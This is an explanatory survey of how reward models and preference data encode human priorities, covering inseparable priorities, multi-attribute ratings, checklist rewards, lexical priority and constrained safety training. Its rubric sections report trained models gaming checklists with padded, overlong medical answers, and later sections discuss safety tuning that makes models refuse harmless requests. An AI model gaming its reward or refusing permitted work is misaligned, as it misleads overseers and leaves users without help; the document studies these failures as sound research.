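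$$\Delta_F = u(F \text{ with A here}) - u(F \text{ with B here})$$

where F is the background and u is the value that the priority gives to a whole rule.

A priority is perfectly separable if this gap is the same for every background. "Save as many people as possible" is an example, since saving five people instead of one is better by the same amount whatever happens elsewhere. A priority is inseparable if A is better with some backgrounds and B is better with others. It is perfectly inseparable if the gap is +δ for half the backgrounds and −δ for the other half. Even-handedness in the joke example is perfectly inseparable, because a joke about the prime minister helps if the chatbot also jokes about the opposition leader and does equal harm if it doesn't.

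Flanigan and Si prove that models with one score per output, including the Bradley–Terry model, correspond exactly to people whose priorities are all perfectly separable and who are never undecided. They also prove that perfectly inseparable priorities do not affect comparisons of single outputs. An annotator who sees only one input must combine the gaps across all possible backgrounds into one verdict. The gaps for A include equally many +δs and −δs, so flipping every sign to get the gaps for B produces the same list. Any method of combining them that treats all backgrounds alike must therefore give A and B equal support, and the verdict depends only on the annotator's other priorities.

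Those other priorities carry less weight than they would if the annotator didn't have the inseparable one, so the annotator's choices may be less consistent. But a person who lacks the inseparable priority and is a little noisier would produce the same data. So even if the developer knows that the priority might exist, unlimited comparisons can't show whether its weight is zero, just under 100%, or anything in between.

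The proof's weakest assumption is that annotators treat all backgrounds alike. They may have a particular background in mind, such as what they have seen the chatbot do. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier finding that the rewards people give an agent tend to depend on its whole policy. An annotator who has noticed that the chatbot avoids joking about the opposition might start choosing jokes about the opposition. Those choices give some evidence that the annotator values even-handedness, but a reward model would treat them as a preference for jokes about the opposition, and training on them could bias the chatbot against the opposition.

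### Sharing two goods

Flanigan and Si's first example has two goods and two possible recipients, the person's relative and a stranger. The system decides separately who gets each good. Suppose the person gives equality 99% of the weight and family 1%.

| Rule | Equality | Family | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both goods to the relative | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| One good each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.995 |
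| Both goods to the stranger | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each comparison, the person chooses who should get one of the goods. Choosing the relative over the stranger raises equality from 0 to 1 if the other good goes to the stranger, and lowers it from 1 to 0 if the other good goes to the relative. These effects on equality cancel, but the value for family rises by 0.5 in both cases, so the only consistent tendency in the data is towards the relative. A learner with unlimited comparisons infers that this person cares only about family, and gives both goods to the relative. That result is worth 0.01 to someone for whom sharing is worth 0.995. The more egalitarian the person is, the closer the chosen rule comes to being the worst one available.

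If the clicks are noisy, the comparisons will split almost 50–50, and a developer could easily mistake that for indifference. But a system that always picks the higher-scoring option will still give everything to the relative, however small the difference in scores.

In the second example, the priority does affect the comparison data, but in a misleading way. Suppose someone wants two food banks, North and South, to get 55% and 45% of deliveries, and there are two deliveries to assign. A rule's value is minus the sum of the squared differences between the actual shares and the targets.

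| North's share | Value |
|---|---|
| 100% | −0.405 |
| 50% | −0.005 |
| 0% | −0.605 |

One delivery each is clearly best. Now ask who should get the first delivery. If the second goes to South, choosing North is better by 0.6. If the second goes to North, choosing North is worse by 0.4. Someone who averages the two cases favours North by 0.1, and does the same when asked about the second delivery. The comparisons therefore favour North both times, and the system sends everything there. A target just above one half has turned into a wish for North to have it all. (The proof also covers some other ways of summing up the backgrounds, but not a person who looks only at the smallest gap.)

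The loop test wouldn't detect either problem, because a decision between two options contains no loop. Inseparable priorities are another possible cause of misfit, because with more than two options they can produce cycles, or gaps that no scores fit.

### Rewards given step by step

Developers often train robots and software agents to maximise the total of a reward given at each step, which depends only on the current state and the action taken. Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward of this kind. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Four policies satisfy it, one for each direction, but no stepwise reward ranks all four above every other policy, because the reward for moving left from one square can't depend on which way the agent moves from the others. Another of their tasks is to take each of two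 actions in exactly one of two states, which has the same structure as sharing two goods.

Such tasks don't seem to be rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small artificial environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, no reward could express some of the sets. This happened more often when the acceptable policies were less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm for small environments that the developer can describe completely, which finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

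*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) considers agents with several separate rewards, for example one for each group of users. It proves that a single stepwise reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on these rewards only if the ranking follows a fixed weighted sum of them. Apart from trivial cases, a stepwise reward therefore cannot rank policies by how the worst-off group does, or by helpfulness once safety has passed a threshold. It also generally cannot express caution about total reward, such as preferring a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. An instruction like "always be able to return to the start" depends on what the agent could do as well as on what it does, and no single reward expresses it in every environment.

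These results are about ranking all policies correctly. Some reward can make any one chosen policy the best, as long as that policy always takes the same action in the same state. For example, a developer could give 1 point for sending the first good to the relative and 1 for sending the second to the stranger. One fair rule then comes first with 2 points, but the other fair rule gets none and ranks below the two unfair rules, which get 1 each. Skalse and Abate argue that the full ranking matters because training seldom finds the best policy in a complex environment.

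Adding the past to the state would also help, because a reward could then favour giving the second good to the person who didn't receive the first. Abel and colleagues warn that rewards based on history become hard to learn as the history gets longer. For a chatbot that should treat all its users equally, the history would have to include other users' conversations.

### Comparing sets of answers

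Single comparisons can fail to correct a lack of variety in a chatbot's replies to the same prompt. Suppose a chatbot asked for a random digit gives 7 in 30% of its replies and 3 in only 5%. Annotators have no reason to prefer either digit, so both get equal scores. Under the formula for the best policy, equal scores leave the old probabilities unchanged, so the chatbot still favours 7.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, train on comparisons between groups of answers instead. They replace DPO's score for one answer with an average over the k answers in a group:

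$$\frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{\pi(y_i|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i|x)}$$

They first trained a language model on about 3,000 pairs of groups, in which the better group contained evenly spread random numbers and the worse one didn't. On 100 test prompts, the group version of DPO spread its numbers more evenly than ordinary DPO 80% of the time. They also trained an image generator to draw people in various occupations. Each preferred group had six images covering three races and both genders, and the rejected images came from the original generator. The table gives the chance that two random draws from a set of images show different genders or races.

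| Training | Gender (maximum 0.50) | Race (maximum 0.67) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | 0.124 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.318 | 0.454 |
| DPO on single images | 0.283 | 0.447 |
| DPO on groups of six | 0.353 | 0.516 |

All three kinds of training made the images much more varied, and comparing groups added a little more variety. Stories also became more evenly spread across five genres. But the researchers built the groups themselves, so the experiments test how to train on such labels, not whether people can supply them.

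The formula also limits what the method can learn from the labels, because it still scores a group by averaging its members' scores. Suppose annotators prefer one romance and one mystery to two romances, and also to two mysteries. The first preference requires the mystery to score higher than the romance, and the second requires the opposite. The method can correct a known bias, as when the rejected groups contain too many 7s, but it can't represent a preference for variety itself.

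### Comparing whole policies

In the first example, the developer could ask the person to compare whole rules: would they rather give both goods to the relative or one to each? That one answer would tell the learner something it couldn't get from any number of comparisons between single decisions. Whitfill and Slocum's annotators judged whole models, but the models differed on only three prompts. Johnston, Vossler and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, asked people online to choose between policies for prioritising COVID-19 patients. Participants' choices varied widely, and some participants were indifferent in the final question. People can evidently answer such questions, but the variety in their answers doesn't show how well they understood what each policy would do.

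Larger policies are much harder to judge. Twenty decisions with two options each allow more than a million rules, and Flanigan and Si doubt that people have exact values for so many. Annotators also can't see a pattern by reading a few conversations. If a chatbot sends 50% of men and 60% of women with the same symptoms to a doctor, a standard statistical test needs nearly 400 answers per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A table of referral rates would make the difference obvious, but the person who designs the table decides which patterns annotators can notice.

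### Stating the priority or imposing it

Flanigan and Si propose what they call priority-aware learning.

1. Ask people to describe in words how the system should and shouldn't behave.
2. Translate each priority into a formula that gives a value to a whole rule.
3. Ask for comparisons, and use the formulas to work out what each reply implies about the weights.
4. Ask people why they answered as they did, add any new priorities, and reinterpret the earlier replies.

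In the food bank example, a learner given the information that the person wanted deliveries in those proportions would not infer from the replies that they wanted to send everything North. In the first example, the comparisons contain no information about the weight on equality, so the developer would have to ask about it separately. Nobody has tested the procedure, and translating words into formulas is an obvious weak point. "Treat men and women equally" could mean giving the same answer to matched questions or having the same overall referral rate, and the person who said it may not know which they meant.

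A developer can also impose the priority as a constraint, for instance by requiring referral rates for matched questions to differ by no more than two percentage points and training for helpfulness within that limit. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms that maximise one reward while keeping another above a threshold. They also sketch a more general method, which they haven't tested. It expresses the goal as a smooth function of the separate totals, such as a softened version of "the worst-off group's total", and adjusts the policy to increase that function's value. At any moment the method is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of the rewards, but the weights change with the totals, so improvements for a group that has fallen behind count for more until it catches up.

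If equal treatment is imposed as a constraint, its priority doesn't have to be inferred from comparisons, but someone still has to decide which cases should match and what counts as a matching answer. For example, ibuprofen can harm the baby in later pregnancy. A chatbot that warns only pregnant users about this isn't treating users unequally, but a rule requiring identical answers would penalise it for good advice.

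## Scoring qualities separately and giving some priority over others

To put a limit on one quality, or count it more heavily than another, a developer needs a separate score for it. In the multi-attribute format, annotators rate each answer on several qualities, such as correctness, safety and clarity, and the reward model learns to predict every rating. The model outputs a list of scores, called a multi-attribute reward. For the headache question, an annotator might give the answer with the warnings 4 out of 4 for safety and 2 for clarity, and the one-line answer 2 for safety and 4 for clarity. If the annotator had only picked the first answer as better, the data would not show that they found the second one clearer.

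### Five ratings per answer

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe how the chipmaker Nvidia built an open dataset of this kind.

1. The researchers collected 10,681 prompts, mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and two answers to each.
2. At least three annotators rated every answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more annotators joined.
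3. The researchers kept the three sets of ratings that agreed best, and dropped the prompts on which annotators still differed by more than 2 points.
4. They gave a language model a new last layer that puts out five numbers, and trained it to make the squared difference between its predictions and the ratings as small as possible.

Annotators' agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 in the first batches to 0.79 in the final data, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clearer guidelines explain part of the rise, but the project also excluded about half of its annotations, some of which may have reflected real differences of opinion. Agreement on coherence reached only 0.43.

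A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on these ratings scored 88.8% on RewardBench. The same model trained on Bai and colleagues' much larger set of pairwise comparisons scored 73.9%. The format does not explain the whole difference. Nvidia's first HelpSteer dataset used the same five ratings, but it had only one annotator per answer and the answers came from weaker chatbots. The model trained on it scored only 66.1%.

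Ratings give scores on different prompts a common zero, which comparisons can't do. Annotators use the same scale for every prompt, so a 4 on one prompt is meant to be better than a 2 on another. Ratings still don't measure how much each prompt matters.

### Two weightings, two winners

To train a chatbot, the Nvidia researchers had to turn the five scores back into one. They used

$$0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

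and chose these weights because they best separated the good answers from the bad ones in RewardBench. For ordinary DPO they used even less of the data, taking the answer with the higher helpfulness rating as the winner and discarding ties.

Adding up the scores brings back much of what a single score loses. Here are three answers to the headache question, scored under three weightings of the same ratings.

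| Answer | Safety | Clarity | Safety 70%, clarity 30% | Safety 30%, clarity 70% | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with every warning | 4 | 2 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| B, one line | 2 | 4 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| C, in between | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The first weighting picks A and the second picks B, although the ratings are the same. With equal weights A and B tie, and the total of 3.0 no longer shows that one is safe and the other clear. Answer C never wins, because under any weights at least one of A and B scores 3.0 or more. Yet neither beats C on both qualities, and many people might choose it as a compromise. A weighted sum also can't represent a preference cycle, as Huang and colleagues point out about multi-attribute models in general.

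So it matters who sets the weights. HelpSteer2 in effect used a benchmark to set the weight on correctness. According to Wang, engineers tune the weights for self-driving cars in test scenarios, and nobody claims that the result is a defensible ethical judgement. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) instead uses HelpSteer2's attributes to define many targets, and tests whether a model can steer towards each. Letting users choose their own weights makes sense for verbosity, but less so for safety when someone other than the user is at risk.

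### Learning the weights from comparisons

The right weights may also depend on the prompt, since safety matters more in a question about drugs than in an arithmetic problem. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that sets the weights for each prompt.

They started from UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and six other datasets. UltraFeedback holds GPT-4's ratings of instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, along with an overall score. Developers usually reduce these to pairs, which gives two answers rated 1 and 5 the same label as two answers rated 2 and 3. ArmoRM predicts the ratings themselves, 19 in all. A small second network reads the prompt and puts out 19 weights that add up to one. The final score is

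$$R = \sum_i g_i(x)\,\bigl(r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}\bigr)$$

where g_i(x) is the weight of quality i for prompt x and r_i is its score. Most of the scores rose with the length of the answer, so the researchers set each λ_i to bring the correlation with verbosity to zero. This removes a bias towards padding, but it can also take credit away from an answer that is longer because it contains a necessary warning.

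ArmoRM, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 89.0 on RewardBench. The Bradley–Terry model it was built on scored 83.6, and Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter model scored 89.3. Its largest gains over the Bradley–Terry model were on harder chat prompts and on reasoning. Some of the reasoning gain may come from the data, which included 80,000 pairs about steps in mathematical solutions.

ArmoRM learned the weights from pairwise comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry loss. If most annotators miss wrong doses, the second network will give safety little weight on questions about doses, however good the safety scores are. Developers can read the weights, which makes such an error easier to find but doesn't prevent it.

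### Overlapping ratings and halo effects

Weights are hard to interpret when the qualities overlap. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness is 0.94, so either rating predicts about 89% of the variation in the other. Together they have 76% of the weight in Nvidia's formula, so most of the total comes from something close to a single quality counted twice. Coherence has the other 24%, but its ratings hardly vary because nearly every answer was coherent. A typical difference in coherence changes the total by about 0.3 points, while a typical difference in the other two changes it by about 1.8. ArmoRM's list has a similar overlap because it includes a helpfulness score from each of two datasets, which the researchers kept separate because different judges had worked from different instructions.

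Some of the overlap is real, since a wrong answer seldom helps anyone. Some may be a halo effect, in which one strong impression influences every rating. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920. In HelpSteer2 the same person rated all five qualities of an answer, so the correlation alone doesn't show how much each explanation contributes. A developer can test for a halo by changing one quality and keeping the others fixed. If messy formatting lowers the correctness ratings of an answer whose facts haven't changed, those ratings partly reflect formatting. Having different annotators rate each quality avoids the problem but multiplies the cost.

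HelpSteer2 also has no rating for safety. Reward models trained on it still did well on RewardBench's safety questions, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that helpful answers tend to be safe, but that association doesn't help when the more helpful answer is dangerous.

### Checklists written for one prompt

A rubric replaces general qualities with a checklist for a single prompt. A judge, usually a language model, decides whether the answer meets each item, and the reward is the share of the total weight that it earns:

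$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here w_j is the weight of item j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets the item and 0 if it doesn't.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write 7 to 20 rubric items for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, working from reference answers. The models labelled each item, and the researchers set the weight for each label by hand: 1.0 for "essential", 0.7 for "important", 0.3 for "optional" and 0.9 for avoiding a "pitfall". They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with several kinds of reward and tested it on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark that grades answers against checklists written by physicians.

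| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Checklist written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Checklist written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Checklist written by people | 34.8% |

Checklists helped, but the reference answer alone accounted for 7.8 of the 12 points between the first row and the best one. HealthBench also grades by checklist, which favours models trained with checklists. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the relative gain over plain ratings was at most 7%. A fixed list of general items, such as "the response is concise", did worse than checklists written for each prompt.

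In all three checklist rows of the table, the judge read the whole list and gave one overall rating. Gunjal and colleagues found that this worked better than adding up scores for each item, and they called fixed weighted sums brittle.

### Buying back a missed item

The weakness of a sum shows in a small rubric for the headache question.

| Item | Weight | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right doses | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
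| Tells people with a sudden, severe headache to see a doctor | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Suggests rest | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Suggests drinking water | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Mentions caffeine | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Suggests a headache diary | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| **Share of the weight** | | **63%** | **69%** |

Answer Y omits the advice that could save a life and still wins, because four easy items are worth more than one important one.

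*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same thing in training. It trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical rubrics and measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on each prompt's own checklist. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria from physicians, which were never used in training. One criterion, for instance, is whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in text.

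| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Items added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Items added up, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Items added up, with answers half as long at most | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same items in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same items, one overall verdict | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

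With the items added up, coverage rose while appropriateness fell by more than half, and the trained model's answers were about four times as long. The model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The researchers could see the incentive before any training. When they edited the original model's answers to name one more relevant item without discussing it, the reward rose by 7.3 points, but when they deleted the most important advice, it fell by only 0.9.

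Grouping helps because meeting an easy item adds little reward unless the model also meets the rest of its group. Suppose a group has three items, each with a weight of 1, and the model always meets one easy item, meets another half the time, and meets the hard one 10% of the time, independently. If it learns to meet the second easy item every time, its average reward rises by 0.5 under a plain sum, but by only 0.15 under a reward that gives 3 when the model meets all three items and 0 otherwise. If it then learns to meet the hard item 60% of the time, its average reward rises by 0.5 under the sum and by 1.5 under the group reward.

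The method in the last row adds a failure clause to each group, which cancels the group's credit under a condition such as delaying urgent care. It scored only about two points higher than the same method without the clauses. Giving partial credit within groups did about as well as all-or-nothing credit, so scoring items in groups rather than individually may matter more than the all-or-nothing rule.

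No version returned to the original model's level of appropriateness, though that model covered much less of each checklist. The scoring still adds the groups together, so extra material can still raise the total. An AI model, not clinicians, gave all these scores. In writing tasks, appropriateness rose by 16 points even with a plain sum, so the collapse isn't universal.

### Qualities nobody listed

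Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues found a similar reversal in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and attributed it to what the rubrics leave out. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, using a judge that agreed closely with three leading AI models. When those three models compared the trained model with the original, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts if they were shown the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% if they were not.

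On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness. This happened because 90.2% of the checklists' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 8.6% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble.

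The two explanations are compatible. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, changing only how the same items were combined recovered between a third and two fifths of the lost appropriateness. Missing penalties could account for much of the rest. Grouping items also calls for caution, because Mahmoud and colleagues found that in 36% of the cases where judges wrongly gave credit, the item had several parts and the answer met only some of them. A group whose items must all be met is itself an item with many parts, so scoring it requires the kind of check that judges often get wrong.

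The quality of the judge also matters. During medical training, the share of newly earned credit that all three reference models rejected rose from 39% to 65% with a cheaper, weaker judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a better one.

### Lexical priority

In a sum, enough of one quality always makes up for a lack of another. A developer may want to rule this out, so that no amount of charm makes up for a dangerous dose. Under lexical priority, no gain in a lower value makes up for any loss in a higher one. The name comes from dictionaries, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. With safety s ahead of helpfulness h,

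$$A \succ B \iff s_A > s_B \;\text{ or }\; (s_A = s_B \text{ and } h_A > h_B)$$

If both ratings are whole numbers from 0 to 4, a weighted sum gives exactly this order. Five times safety plus helpfulness works, because one step in safety adds 5 and helpfulness can differ by at most 4. With ratings to the nearest hundredth, the weight on safety has to exceed 400.

If safety and helpfulness can each take any value in a range, no weight on safety is large enough to give it strict priority, and no other formula that gives each answer a single score can do so either. The economist Gérard Debreu showed this in 1954. Suppose such a formula did exist. At each safety level, the most helpful answer must score higher than the least helpful one, so some fraction lies between their scores. Every answer at a safer level must score higher than every answer at a less safe level, so each level has a different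 fraction. But a continuous scale has more safety levels than there are fractions, so no such formula can exist.

Annotators' ratings take only a few values, so Debreu's result seldom matters for the labels themselves. Risk causes a more practical problem.

### The weight as an exchange rate

A chatbot can rarely be certain that an answer is safe. Suppose an unsafe answer costs 20 points of helpfulness. A policy that maximises the average score will then accept a risk p of an unsafe answer for a gain of 2 in helpfulness whenever

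$$2 > 20\,p$$

that is, for any risk below 10%. The weight has become an exchange rate between helpfulness and danger. Raising it to 2,000 lowers the acceptable risk to 0.1%, which still allows 1,000 unsafe answers in a million. No finite weight brings it to zero.

Comparisons don't reveal how much weight safety should get. If the safe answer wins every time, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the score gap widens, so no finite gap is best. After 1,000 wins out of 1,000, a developer can be fairly sure that the gap is at least 5.8, but gaps of 10 and 100 fit the data almost equally well. The fitted gap depends on when training stopped and on the other pairs in the data, and it determines how policy training trades safety against other qualities. The comparisons also can't show whether annotators give safety strict priority or only prefer it strongly.

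In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) trace the difference to continuity, one of the axioms of expected utility. Continuity requires that for any good, middling and terrible outcome, some gamble between the good and the terrible one is exactly as attractive as the middling one. A person who rejects every gamble with any chance of a fatal dose violates this axiom. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that if preferences satisfy the other axioms, expected utility still works, but each outcome gets a list of numbers to compare in order. Shakerinava and colleagues show that when only one outcome is unacceptable, two numbers are enough: the chance of avoiding it, and the expected value if it is avoided.

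### Training with a limit

These four policies show how the methods differ. The last three columns list helpfulness minus the weight times the chance of an unsafe answer.

| Policy | Chance of an unsafe answer | Helpfulness | Weight 20 | Weight 500 | Weight 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses medical questions | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives cautious advice | 0.1% | 6 | 5.98 | 5.5 | −4 |
| Gives full advice | 1% | 8 | 7.8 | 3 | −92 |
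| Guesses when unsure | 5% | 8.5 | 7.5 | −16.5 | −491.5 |

The three weights lead to full advice, cautious advice and refusal. Few developers could say in advance which weight they want, but they may be able to say how much risk they would accept.

Constrained training starts from that limit. In Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, annotators compare the same two answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. One model learns a reward from the first set of labels and another learns a cost from the second. Training then looks for the policy with

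$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] \le d$$

where d is the limit. The algorithm subtracts the cost from the reward with a weight, raising the weight while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when there is room to spare. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) applies a similar constraint to preference optimisation.

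With a limit of 0.5% on unsafe answers, the best choice in the table is to give full advice 44% of the time and cautious advice otherwise, for an average helpfulness of 6.9. The developer never had to name an exchange rate, but the limit implies one of about 222 helpfulness points per unsafe answer. Because the limit applies to the average over all answers, the unsafe ones can all fall on one type of question or one group of users. Shakerinava and colleagues note that constrained training may need this kind of randomising, and that the best policy can depend on the starting situation. Neither is true of lexicographic training, which would refuse every time in this example.

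### Gates and ordered pairs

A gate gives some qualities priority within the reward for each answer by cancelling the reward if the answer fails on one of them. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, cancels all credit for an answer that falls into a listed pitfall, even if the answer is correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) labels every checklist item as essential or additional. A developer could turn these labels into a gate by setting the reward to zero whenever an answer fails an essential item.

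With a gate, an answer that fails an essential item earns 0, however good its extras are. But when passing is a matter of chance, training favours the way of answering with the highest average reward, so better extras can still outweigh a risk of failure. Suppose a bold way of answering passes the gate 90% of the time and earns 1 when it does, while a careful way always passes and earns 0.8. The bold way averages 0.9, so training favours it even though it fails one time in ten.

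Lexicographic reinforcement learning maximises the first objective, then improves the second only among policies that do equally well on the first. Shakerinava and colleagues say such optimisation is still challenging, though they cite algorithms from 2022 that provably converge. Nobody can fully optimise a large language model for safety before starting on helpfulness.

In *SPA*, Huang, Wang and Zhang (2025) use ordered pairs of answers to approximate a strict priority of harmlessness over helpfulness. A language model writes several answers to a risky prompt, scores each on both qualities, and then writes an improved answer. Each training pair ranks the more harmless answer first, using helpfulness only to break ties. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs from 300 prompts and had GPT-4o grade the results out of ten.

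| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.62 | 5.23 |
| Weighted sum, harmlessness 60% | 9.87 | 6.14 |
| Weighted sum, harmlessness 90% | 9.90 | 6.17 |
| Self-Criticism, which adds up no scores | 9.65 | 7.68 |
| Ordered pairs | 9.90 | 7.14 |

The ordered pairs matched the best weighted sum on harmlessness and beat it by about a point on helpfulness. On a different set of prompts, the same trained model became more harmless (from 8.22 to 9.29), but the priority made it less helpful (from 6.11 to 5.26).

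The results are weaker evidence about real conflicts between the two values than they seem to be. The researchers kept a prompt only if the improved answer beat all the others on both qualities. In the training loss, they also gave more weight to pairs whose answers differed more in the sum of the two scores, even though lexical priority was meant to avoid using that sum. If one answer is 2 points safer and 2 points less helpful than the other, the sums are equal and the pair has no influence on training.

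### When trivial risks block large benefits

The table of four policies gives the strongest case against strict priority. The safest policy refuses every medical question, yet it beats the cautious policy by being 0.1 percentage points safer, however good the cautious policy's advice is. Helpfulness counts only when two policies tie on safety, and with continuous risk estimates they almost never tie exactly. Measurement error makes this worse, because a safety score of 3.61 beats one of 3.60 even if the difference is noise. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where the values can't be traded against each other, and that such cases may be uncommon. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* reports that aggressive safety tuning can make models refuse harmless requests.

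Refusing to answer also carries risk. Someone with a sudden, severe headache who gets no answer may not learn that they need a doctor. If annotators rate refusals as perfectly safe, the safety score omits this harm, and a strict priority on safety then favors refusal over any answer rated even slightly less safe.

Treating small differences in safety as ties can create cycles. This can happen, for example, when differences of up to 0.1 count as ties and helpfulness decides between tied answers.

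| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.56 | 1 |
| B | 3.50 | 2 |
| C | 3.44 | 3 |

A and B are within 0.1 of each other on safety, and so are B and C, so helpfulness decides both comparisons. B beats A, and C beats B. But A is 0.12 safer than C, so safety decides that comparison and A beats C.

A fixed threshold avoids the cycle. Every answer with a risk below some level, such as one in 10,000, counts as safe enough, and the developer ranks those answers by helpfulness. Huang, Wang and Zhang define their priority this way, as reaching a set level of safety before improving helpfulness, although their training pairs use the stricter order. A threshold still treats a risk just above the line very differently from one just below it, and it works only if the developer can estimate risks that small. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, the developer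 would need to check about 30,000 answers and find no failures. For rare and severe harms, the developer will therefore often have to rely on a rule about content, such as never giving a dose above the limit on the packet.

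## Collecting the reasons behind a choice

Ratings and checklists cover only the qualities that a developer thought to list. An annotator who writes a rationale, a short reason for the choice, can name any quality at all. Suppose three annotators all prefer the headache answer with the warnings to the one-line answer. The first finds it more accurate, because taking both drugs isn't fine for everybody. The second likes its considerate tone, and the third takes its length as a sign of care. Their clicks are identical. But now someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner. (They shouldn't without a doctor's advice, because the combination can cause serious bleeding.)

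| Answer | Correct? | Tone | Sentences | Who would choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, a flat "no, you could bleed" | Yes | Blunt | 1 | The annotator who cares about accuracy |
| E, which sympathises and then approves | No | Warm | 3 | The annotator who cares about tone |
| F, which explains both drugs and then approves | No | Dry | 12 | The annotator who cares about length |

With the three reasons, a developer could have predicted this split. The three clicks give no hint of it.

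### How length gets the credit

A reward model trained on the clicks still has to score the warfarin answers, so in effect it fills in a reason of its own. Take a very simple one that adds up accuracy, tone and length, each multiplied by a weight. A click for A over B changes the weight of feature i by an amount proportional to

$$\bigl(1-\sigma(r_A-r_B)\bigr)\,\bigl(f_i(A)-f_i(B)\bigr)$$

where f_i is the answer's value on that feature. Say the headache answer with the warnings is one point more accurate than its rival, one point kinder and two sentences longer. If the weights start at zero, they grow in the ratio 1 to 1 to 2, and length then accounts for two thirds of the score gap. With weights of 1, 1 and 2, the warfarin answers D, E and F score 3, 7 and 24. The long, wrong answer wins easily.

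The exact share depends on the units, and a neural network has no such list of three features. But it also bases its scores on whatever separates preferred responses from rejected ones, and length is much easier to detect than a dangerous drug combination.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, measured the effect on RM-Bench, a benchmark whose wrong answers are copies of good ones with an error added. One of their reward models, trained on English data, preferred the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were short, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was longer. The accuracy of a second model, built from the same language model but trained on the multilingual part of the data, fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. So a different set of comparisons can remove much of the bias without anyone giving reasons for their choices.

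### The complaint that preferences are thin

Some philosophers and AI researchers think the problem is more fundamental than length. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reduce an approach they call preferentist to four theses.

1. People act, more or less, so as to satisfy their preferences, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
2. To be rational is to maximise expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
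3. An AI system is aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. An AI system is aligned with many people if it does the same for their combined preferences.

They dispute all four. Against the first, they argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, using concepts such as honesty or kindness, so a record of preferences leaves out what produced them. They would rather align a chatbot with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people affected agree on them.

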